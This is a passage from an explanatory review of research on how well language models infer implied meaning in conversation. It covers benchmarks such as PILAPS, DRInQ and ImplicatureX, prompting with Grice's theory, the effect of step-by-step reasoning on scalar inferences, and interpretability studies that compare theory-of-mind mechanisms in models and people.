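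GPT-4 reached 86.5%, the human average, when the researchers gave it five examples of step-by-step reasoning to imitate. In one item it had been getting wrong, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it." The answer key lists "yes", because there is a bus, though an unreliable one. GPT-4 gave this answer for five of the six wordings of the test once it wrote out its reasoning, and for none before. But someone with a train to catch might reasonably take the reply to mean "no". Some of the mistakes people made also came from ambiguous items or errors in the key, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target.

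Both GPT-4 and people did worse on particularised implicatures like Barb's, which depend on the occasion, than on generalised ones like "some". GPT-4 did better than Cohere's tuned model mainly on the generalised kind, and the two were about equal on the particularised kind.

Hu and colleagues compared seven models with 374 people. The smallest models did no better than chance, and accuracy jumped once a model had more than a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came near human accuracy on some tasks, but all the models were weakest on jokes, irony and broken maxims. When people chose a wrong answer, it was usually the literal one and rarely one based on association. Text-davinci-002 showed the same pattern but chose the literal answer more often than people did.

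Hu and colleagues also removed the stories, leaving only the remark and the question about it. Models and people both lost the most accuracy on irony and much less on indirect requests. This fits Morgan's idea that many requests depend on custom, since a remark such as "I am getting cold" suggests a request even without a story. The result also means that a high score on indirect requests is weak evidence that a model uses the story.

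Newer models now do well on most of these tests. For 55% of the jokes, text-davinci-002 picked the punchline that people preferred. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got every joke right on nearly the same set. It scored 86% on the yes-or-no items, the same as the human average.

### Longer dialogue and a second language

The 2026 figures come from *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a benchmark published in November with 943 items in English and 943 in Mandarin Chinese. Two of its three sets of items are the collection that Hu and colleagues used, minus five jokes whose puns don't work in Chinese, and the yes-or-no film dialogue. Language models drafted Chinese versions of both sets with suitable names and idioms, and people corrected them.

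The third set is new and contains 60 longer exchanges in each language, covering jokes, irony and broken maxims. The English ones come from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese ones from *My Own Swordsman*. In one English item, a man arrives as his friend is ready to go home, and the friend says, "Good, perfect timing." The friend is implying that the man can drive him home.

Cao and colleagues tested eight models, four from Chinese companies and four from American ones. The table gives the models' accuracy when the prompt only asked for an answer. Experts composed the "written" items for testing, and the "dialogue" items combine the film and sitcom exchanges.

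| Model | English, written | English, dialogue | Chinese, written | Chinese, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 86% | 95% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88% | 69% | 89% | 80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80% | 56% | 82% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 47% | 66% | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66% | 46% | 72% | 46% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63% | 50% | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 44% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 40% | 38% | 34% |

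Every model did worse on dialogue, but the written column includes indirect requests, which are easy, while the sitcom column covers only the three hardest types. On those three types alone, Llama 3.3 70B scores 68% on written English items and 41% on sitcom ones, a slightly smaller drop than in the full comparison. Gemini falls from 99% to 87%.

The drop could mean that models struggle to connect information across several turns, as Cao and colleagues suggest, or that the sitcom items are harder for people too. To check, they gave the sitcom items to ten native speakers of each language at the University of Cambridge. People averaged 77% in English and 83% in Chinese, so the items are not easy for them either. Most models still did worse than people. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 71% in English and 82% in Chinese, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 23% in Chinese, the score expected from guessing. Gemini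 did better than people in both languages, scoring 87% in English and 90% in Chinese.

Gemini's lead over people is less impressive than it looks. The human sample was only ten students, and the correct answer to a joke item is whatever the scriptwriters wrote, so a person who prefers another punchline is marked wrong. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names to make the shows harder to recognise, but they kept the wording, and transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are free online. The jokes may therefore have been in a model's training data. Memorisation is less likely to explain Gemini's 95% on the written Chinese items, because those versions were new.

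Other recent tests, which used different models, are less favourable. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 15 abilities, including inferring implied meaning. The best model beat the average of each of three groups of people on nine abilities, but the median model did so on only one, which was not inferring implied meaning. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81% on made-up conversational implicatures, while people scored 91%.

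PILAPS probably also understates what some of its models can do. Qwen3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash can all reason at length before answering, but Cao and colleagues turned this off or minimized it so that it wouldn't interfere with their comparison of prompts. Flash models are also built for speed and low cost, so the benchmark doesn't measure the most capable systems.

DeepSeek V4 Flash got only 66% of the English yes-or-no questions right, while Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model, got 75%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first raised the English average across the eight models by nearly six points, so the questions may be hard partly because answering with a quick yes or no leaves a model no room to work out what a reply implies.

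Across all tasks, the four American models averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while the four Chinese models averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese. The Llama models account for the entire drop among the American models, since Gemini scored 93% in both languages. Only about 8% of Llama 3's training data was in languages other than English, which may explain its lower scores in Chinese. With so few companies in each group, a company's home country is a poor explanation for these differences by itself.

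### Literal answers

On the written items, 79% of the models' errors in English and 66% in Chinese were literal readings. Cao and colleagues also compared models with people on the sitcom items. Literal answers made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's for every type of item in both languages.

The gap between models and people in the share of errors that are literal varies widely. For English items about broken maxims, 65% of the models' errors and 60% of people's were literal. For Chinese irony, the shares were 76% for models and 15% for people, but people made only 20 errors there. The model figures also combine all eight models, so they mostly reflect the weaker ones, which make the most errors. Gemini made only 18 errors on the Chinese sitcom items, and a sixth of them were literal. A bias towards literal readings is well established for small models, but the evidence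 for it in the best model is weak.

### The same question in a different situation

A model may also choose the right answer because the words usually carry that meaning. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request at nearly any table, so a model can interpret it correctly without considering the situation. The benchmark *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) prevents this by keeping the question the same and changing the context. For example, "Have you done your homework?" means "stop playing" when a stern father asks his daughter while she plays a video game, but when a panicked student asks her classmates, it means that she hasn't done hers.

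For the benchmark, GPT-4o expanded 30 everyday questions into 300. For each one, it generated situations in which a speaker would use the question to scold, offer, apologise and so on, along with the comment implied in each situation. The test-taker reads the question and one situation and chooses among five comments. One of the wrong comments is what the question would mean without context, and the other three are what it would mean in other situations. A model that relies on the wording alone therefore can't tell which answer is right.

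Paid annotators also took the test, and Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five people agreed. They tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on 400 of the harder ones. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65%. GPT-5 scored 62% and GPT-5 nano 45%, while people averaged 88%. (The paper's introduction instead names GPT-4o as the best model, with 76%, but its full results give GPT-4o 62%.)

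The gap of about 20 points comes partly from how Arai and Ren chose the items. They picked many of the 400 because annotators had disagreed with a model, or with the answer that GPT-4o had originally written. They then counted whatever most annotators had chosen as the correct answer, which favours people. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set. The hard items are still useful for finding out how models go wrong, but 67% is a poor guide to how well o3, or any model released since, would understand ordinary questions.

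The models read too much into the remarks, the reverse of the literal errors in PILAPS. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the models chose the interpretation that the younger one clearly couldn't manage. In another, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks with a sheepish look for the volume to be turned down. People took this as just a request, but the models chose an apology for not having considered the child's love of music.

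Arai and Ren conclude that models read too much into single details, such as "confidently" or "sheepish", and are too ready to suspect bad intentions. The multiple-choice format exaggerates this tendency. Three of the four wrong answers are implied comments and only one is the plain reading, so a model that chose its wrong answers at random would seem to over-interpret in three out of four errors. The shopping example is stronger evidence, because an offer of help is also the most obvious meaning of the question.

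### Telling the model how to interpret

Researchers have tried to improve models' answers by changing the prompt. In PILAPS, they used one prompt for general step-by-step reasoning and another about what the speaker was thinking, feeling or intending. After the model wrote out its reasoning, they gave it that reasoning along with the question.

Prompting models to consider the speaker's mind helped more consistently, but only slightly. On the sitcom items, it raised average accuracy by 3 points in English and 6 in Chinese. Llama 3.3 70B gained 4 points across all the English tasks and 6 across the Chinese ones, while Gemini, which had little room to improve, lost 1 or 2. On the written items, this prompt also reduced literal readings from 79% of errors to 73% in English and from 66% to 60% in Chinese, while general step-by-step reasoning raised that share slightly. Some errors shifted from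 literal readings to other wrong answers, so a model can recognize that the speaker means something else without working out what. Davis raised the same problem about Grice's maxims.

Arai and Ren wrote prompts to address the mistakes they had found. They instructed the model to interpret the speaker charitably in one prompt, to ignore irrelevant details in another, and to consider the plain question first and then how the context changes it in a third. The third worked best. On the full set, prompts like these raised GPT-5 nano's score from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 mini's from 71% to 81%, but did almost nothing for larger models.

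*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) directly tested whether pragmatic theory helps by putting it in the prompt. It gave models, including GPT-4o and several smaller ones, a short summary of either Grice's theory or relevance theory and told them to reason accordingly. It used five of the seven tasks from Hu and colleagues, leaving out the jokes and a task on whether two sentences belong together.

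Every model did better with Grice's theory in the prompt than when it answered directly or reasoned step by step without a theory. The gains ranged from 3 points for a small Llama model to almost 10 for Microsoft's phi-4, and were largest for irony. GPT-4o did better than the human average. Relevance theory also helped all but one model, though usually a little less. Larger models improved by 1 to 3 points when the prompt only named a theory.

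Models do better when prompted with Grice's theory, but this is not evidence that he was right about how people understand each other. A model that improves when given the name of a theory must already have learned something about it, and Sato and colleagues suspect that Grice's theory helped more because it appears more often in training text. The summary also states that a speaker who openly breaks a maxim means something else, which is a strong clue because the test has many such speakers. In the program by Tsvilodub and colleagues, checking replies against the maxims added little.

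### Whether people prefer the replies

All these tests measure how well a model understands what a speaker means, but people who use a chatbot mostly care about how the chatbot responds. For *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 indirect messages like those a user might send. Each implied a wish for information, a wish for advice, or only a feeling. For example, "I don't know how to start this assignment" is a request for help, although it contains no question.

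Five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, answered each message twice, once with a prompt that described the kind of wish behind the message. In the main experiment, 84 people each rated a selection of answers on a five-point scale without knowing which ones came from prompts with the description. They rated those answers as more relevant and better overall. The differences were small, at most 0.4 points for any of the three kinds of message, and smallest for requests for information.

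In a follow-up, 29 other people saw ten pairs of answers side by side and chose the answer written with the description 68% of the time. That figure can't be generalised to all the answers, because Hota and Jokinen picked the pairs from those with the largest differences in rating.

The description also gave the model part of the inference. A separate experiment tested whether models could make that inference themselves by asking them to sort the 30 messages into the three kinds. GPT-4o agreed with the most common human choice on 26 messages, GPT-4 on 22, and GPT-3.5 on 10, the number expected from guessing. People also disagreed with each other. For a typical message, 72% chose the most common label, and for the most ambiguous one, 43% did.

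## Whether language models make the same inference

GPT-4o sorted most of Hota and Jokinen's indirect messages the way people did, but not necessarily for the same reasons. A model could take Barb's reply as a "no" just because people who mention work after an invitation usually don't come, without connecting her words to anything she wants Alan to recognise. Grice's derivation shows that a conclusion is justified, not how anyone reaches it, so it is more useful to compare how models and people reach theirs.

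Researchers can check whether models and people give the same answers and are equally sure of them. They can change what the speaker knows, or what she adds to her remark, and see whether models and people both revise their answers. They can also look inside a model to see whether it interprets remarks using the same parts that it uses to work out what somebody believes, as brain scans suggest people partly do.

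### The same answers

*On the Same Wavelength?* compares models with people in a party game. One player sees a number on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a clue to help the other player guess the number. The guesser has to infer which number the speaker had in mind. For a target of 70, one clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. The researchers collected 40 human guesses for each of 100 clues and gave the same clues to models.

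The largest models came almost as close to the targets as people did. In each family of models, the best model's average guesses typically correlated with people's at more than 0.9. But the models' guesses clustered around a few values, while people's were more spread out. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models (2026)* found a similar difference. A model rated sentences with "only" higher than sentences with "even", as people did, but it gave every "only" sentence the top rating, whereas people's ratings varied. These differences may not mean that the models reason differently, because the human spread comes partly from combining many people, each with their own idea of early winter.

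Ordinary conversation is a harder test. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicatureX, a set of 271 implicatures, each paired with a remark that cancels it. Most come from short written exchanges, 50 from recorded telephone conversations, and the rest from newspaper articles and from spoken sentences containing "some". In one call, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that the family plays there.

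Ninety people rated the likelihood of each implied message from 1 to 7, and models judged it true or false. On the telephone dialogue, people recognised 78% of the implicatures, while the best of the largest models recognised 60%. The table also gives results for two small models, and for a version of the test in which the models judged the message without seeing any conversation.

| Listener | Recognised the message | Accepted it without the conversation | Recognised it and responded to the cancellation |
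|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | not tested | 72% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 78% | 58% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 92% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 44% | 20% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 32B with reasoning | 42% | 42% | 40% |

The speaker conveyed every message in the set, so a model that always answered "true" would score 100%. This probably explains much of the small models' success. Gemma 3 4B accepted 92% of the messages when given no information about the conversation, and Llama 3.3 70B did no better with the conversation than without it. GPT-5.4 scored lower than either, but it accepted more than twice as many messages with the conversation as without it, so it was at least using what the speakers said. On the written exchanges, its score rose from 44% without the exchange to 81% with it.

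The sentences with "some" barely test this inference, since Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 100% on them without seeing what the speaker had said. One item asks whether "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is true, and most people would probably say yes without hearing the speaker either. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models (2026)* also warns that tests limited to "some" and "all" can overestimate what models can do.

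The scoring of ImplicatureX favoured people. The researchers counted an implicature as recognised if people rated it above their own average rating. Half of the items each person saw included the cancellation, which lowered that average, so people could pass an item without thinking the message was probably true, whereas a model had to prefer "true" to "false". People also did six practice items, and had to try again if they gave an unexpected rating. The real gap between people and models on telephone dialogue is therefore probably smaller than 18 points, though it is hard to say by how much.

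### What the speaker adds and what she knows

A listener who has understood an implicature should drop it, or at least doubt it, when the speaker cancels it. For example, the person who lives near the golf course adds, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted an item as fully correct only if the listener first recognised the implicature and then thought it less likely after the cancellation. People did this for 72% of the telephone items, and the best of the largest models, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, did it for 40%.

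Almost all of Qwen's trouble was with recognising the implicatures. It recognised only 42% of them, while people recognised 78%. When Qwen did recognise an implicature, it responded correctly to the cancellation nearly every time, about as often as people, who did so for 92% of the implicatures they recognised.

GPT-5.4 seems to revise its judgements much less readily. With reasoning, it kept its judgement after an irrelevant remark for 96% of the telephone items, but it became less confident after only about a third of the cancellations and more confident after only about a third of the remarks that supported the implicature. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them. However, they could not read GPT-5.4's probabilities directly, so they estimated them from ten answers to each question. If all ten answers were "false", the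 estimated probability could not fall any further. Part of GPT-5.4's apparent resistance to revision may therefore come from this method.

Changing what the speaker knows, as Trott and Bergen did with the broken heater, would test more directly whether a model takes her knowledge into account. False-belief stories are a similar test, but they ask where a character will look for something, not what she means. Language models now solve the standard ones. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that GPT-4o got only 9% right in an earlier study with more varied stories. That study had searched for stories that models would fail, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would go wrong on an ordinary story. Adults sometimes fail altered versions too.

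### Reasoning in steps

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before answering. If models differed from people because they answered too hastily, more reasoning should bring them closer. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested this by varying only how much each model reasoned. In one item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model must say whether it would conclude that she believes not all boys play.

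In 30 of 40 models with downloadable weights, more reasoning made the models interpret "some", "or" (which usually suggests "not both"), or both words more literally. GPT-5 inferred "not all" from "some" about 21 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. The researchers also made one model, Qwen3-8B, answer at various points in its reasoning. It inferred "not all" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 1% after it had finished reasoning.

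People, by contrast, seem to make the inference more often when they have more time. Kou and colleagues cite experiments in which adults who rejected "Some elephants are mammals", presumably because all elephants are, took longer to answer than those who accepted it. Under time pressure, people rejected it less often. Other researchers dispute that the inference takes extra effort, but there is no sign that more time makes people drop it.

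Kou and colleagues think that models use the extra reasoning to check what strictly follows from the sentence. Some caution about inferring "not all" would be reasonable, since a sentence about boys without context doesn't show whether the speaker knows about all of them. The effect also depends on the model and on how the researchers ask the question. Four of the 40 models became less literal, and the effect reversed in Claude models when the answer format changed. OLMo 3 inferred "not all" 76% of the time before its developers trained it on examples of written reasoning, and 40% afterwards, even when it answered immediately.

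For replies like Barb's, more reasoning helped or did no harm. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a large collection of indirect answers by 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models Kou and colleagues tested on that collection became significantly worse. This would be expected if "some" carries its implicature by custom while "I have to work" needs an inference. Reasoning about what having to work implies may then help a model find the answer, while reasoning about the meaning of "some" may lead it to reject the implicature.

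Another way to add reasoning is to make a model calculate like the pragmatic listener of the rational speech act model. *On the Same Wavelength?* did this by having models consider which other clues the speaker could have given. This did not significantly improve the guesses of models that had already reasoned step by step. Their guesses may have been too concentrated for the calculation to change them, or the models may already have been doing something similar, since their written reasoning often compared alternatives.

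The same approach helped models give clues. People guessing from Qwen3 32B's clues missed the target by about 15 points on average, and by 12 when the model had chosen among its candidate clues by simulating a listener. With human clues they missed by 9, but these were the best of six for each target. *On the Same Wavelength?* argues that models learn much of pragmatics from text but still benefit in some cases from reasoning explicitly about the other person.

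Researchers can also teach the reasoning itself. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, trained three small models on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. One set of examples gave only the correct answer, and the other added a short explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote after being told the answer. In one test item, someone considering a flat in New York is asked whether the area is crowded and busy, and replies, "It never sleeps." A model trained with explanations wrote that this suggests an area full of people at all hours and answered "yes", while one trained without them answered "no".

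On real human replies, the best of the three models, Gemma 2 2B, scored 79 out of 100 after training on answers alone and 91 after training with explanations. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 94 without special training. With a different training method, which rewards preferred responses over rejected ones, explanations made Gemma worse. Models trained with explanations also did better on other kinds of unstated meaning, but mostly because the models trained on answers alone had become very poor at these. On one task, about what words like "this" refer to, Gemma scored 16 before training, 4 after training on answers alone and 69 after training with explanations.

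Sravanthi and colleagues then replaced the good explanations with bad ones, and the score fell as low as 2, so the content of the explanations mattered. But the models' answers didn't always match their explanations. Among the answers that Gemma got wrong, 29% came after a correct explanation. For example, when someone asked about big plans for the weekend and heard "I have a number of things to do", the model wrote that the person probably had significant commitments, then answered "no". The explanations in the training data resemble Grice's pattern in one respect, because GPT-4o-mini had each answer before it wrote the explanation and was justifying a conclusion it already had.

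### Looking inside the model

If a model understands implied meaning by reasoning about the speaker's mind, it might use the same internal parts for implicatures and for false-belief stories. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They first gave 48 models a large set of theory-of-mind and pragmatics tests. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. Neither result reveals much about how the models work, since a generally capable model would do better on both kinds of test.

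They therefore disabled parts of 20 of these models to see what would stop working. The method comes from brain research, where it serves to locate regions that respond to thinking about minds:

1. Write stories that require thinking about someone's mind, and control stories that don't. In one target story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them while he is out running. In one control story, a printed bus schedule is out of date.
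2. Give the model each story with a question about it, such as where Tom will look first or what the schedule shows. Record the activity of every *unit*, one of the many numbers the model computes at each layer, just before it answers.
3. Find the units whose activity differs most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units.
4. For comparison, choose an equal number of units whose activity hardly differs.
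5. Set one group of units to zero, run the theory-of-mind, pragmatics and language tests again, and repeat with the other group.

The researchers used four sets of stories about false beliefs and desires, irony and deception, money games, and harmful choices. If models use the same parts for theory of mind and pragmatics, disabling the theory-of-mind units should lower scores on both, and by more than disabling the comparison units does.

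Averaged over all the models and story sets, disabling the targeted units lowered pragmatics scores more than disabling the comparison units did, but the difference was small. The researchers estimate that disabling the comparison units caused about three-quarters as large a fall, so most of the fall came from disabling units in general rather than the targeted ones in particular. General language scores did not fall reliably, but the researchers also couldn't show that pragmatics suffered more than general language did.

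The individual results fit the idea of a shared theory of mind less well than the averages do. Disabling units did more damage than disabling the comparison units only when the researchers had found the units with the belief stories or the money games. The irony and deception stories are the closest to ordinary implicature, but disabling the units found with them did not have the predicted effect, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling. The task format may partly explain this, because with those stories the model had to label a remark as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, whereas with the others it completed a sentence about the story.

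In a further experiment with 13 models, most sets of theory-of-mind units mattered most for *entity tracking*, which here meant remembering which box holds which object. The units may therefore have more to do with tracking where things are than with reasoning about minds. Pragmatics tests often involve tracking things too, which could explain why scores on them fell.

Sahin and colleagues studied this kind of tracking more closely in two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 2 27B. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. The model has to predict where Alice would look for the truck. In a version that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model has to identify the truck's location in the picture. In a version without a story, a computer program copies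 a list and then changes the original, and the model has to give the contents of the copy.

The researchers studied *attention heads*, the components that pick out information from earlier in the text. They copied the output of one head at a time from one prompt into another, for example from a story in which Alice misses the move into one in which she sees it, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. Heads in the middle layers of Qwen tracked whether the belief, the photograph or the copy in the code was out of date, and later heads retrieved the old or the new location accordingly. Much the same middle-layer heads did this in all three cases, with effects that correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

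The researchers also extracted the "out of date" signal from each kind of prompt and added it to the heads while the model was reading about Alice. The signal from the photographs pushed her expected location towards the wrong answer slightly more than the signal from other belief stories did, and the signal from the code pushed it three-quarters as much. The signals transferred less well from beliefs to code. The stories followed only three templates, so the experiment may have missed other machinery that the models use for beliefs, but the part it found does not seem to be specific to minds.

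Other work supports the idea that models have reusable representations of beliefs. *Mechanist (2026)* found separate attention heads for different kinds of belief, including beliefs that the model attributes to someone. These heads developed as the model learned to predict text, and amplifying them improved its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, describes experiments in which researchers could read both the facts of a story and a character's beliefs from two small models. The representation of the facts was fairly stable, but the representation of the character's beliefs changed when the researchers altered the prompt in ways that should not have mattered.

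The evidence therefore indicates that these models use more than prior knowledge and wording, but it doesn't establish a general ability to represent minds. Prior knowledge alone can't explain why GPT-5.4's answers changed once it saw the conversation, or how a model keeps track of what Alice has missed, though it may be enough to explain the perfect scores on "some". A model could keep track of what Alice has missed with a general-purpose mechanism for noticing that a record is out of date. That mechanism would also help it interpret Jonathan's remark about the cold, but it would not explain how a model recognizes irony. Tsvilodub and colleagues and Sahin and colleagues examined the internal workings of models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may work differently.

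### The same doubts about people

The evidence that people reason about the speaker's mind has some of the same weaknesses. Nobody asked the participants in ImplicatureX to judge the implied messages without seeing the conversation, so we don't know how much of their 78% came from knowing what usually happens in such situations. In reference games, a simpler model with no reasoning about the speaker predicted listeners' choices at least as well as the rational speech act model. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that people may sometimes use shortcuts that take less effort than social reasoning.

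A general-purpose mechanism may be enough for much of what people do. *Mindreading in Conversation* proposed that people mostly just monitor who knows what. If so, keeping track of what Jonathan missed is much like remembering that a photograph was taken before the move and so doesn't show it.

One reason to think people do something more is that their brains seem to treat beliefs differently from photographs. Sahin and colleagues report that the right temporo-parietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to matching stories about false photographs or maps, although some researchers dispute this. People also interpret a message differently depending on who sent it. In one reference game, for example, players took a simple computer program's words literally. Sahin and colleagues' experiments don't test for anything like this, because Alice never says anything.
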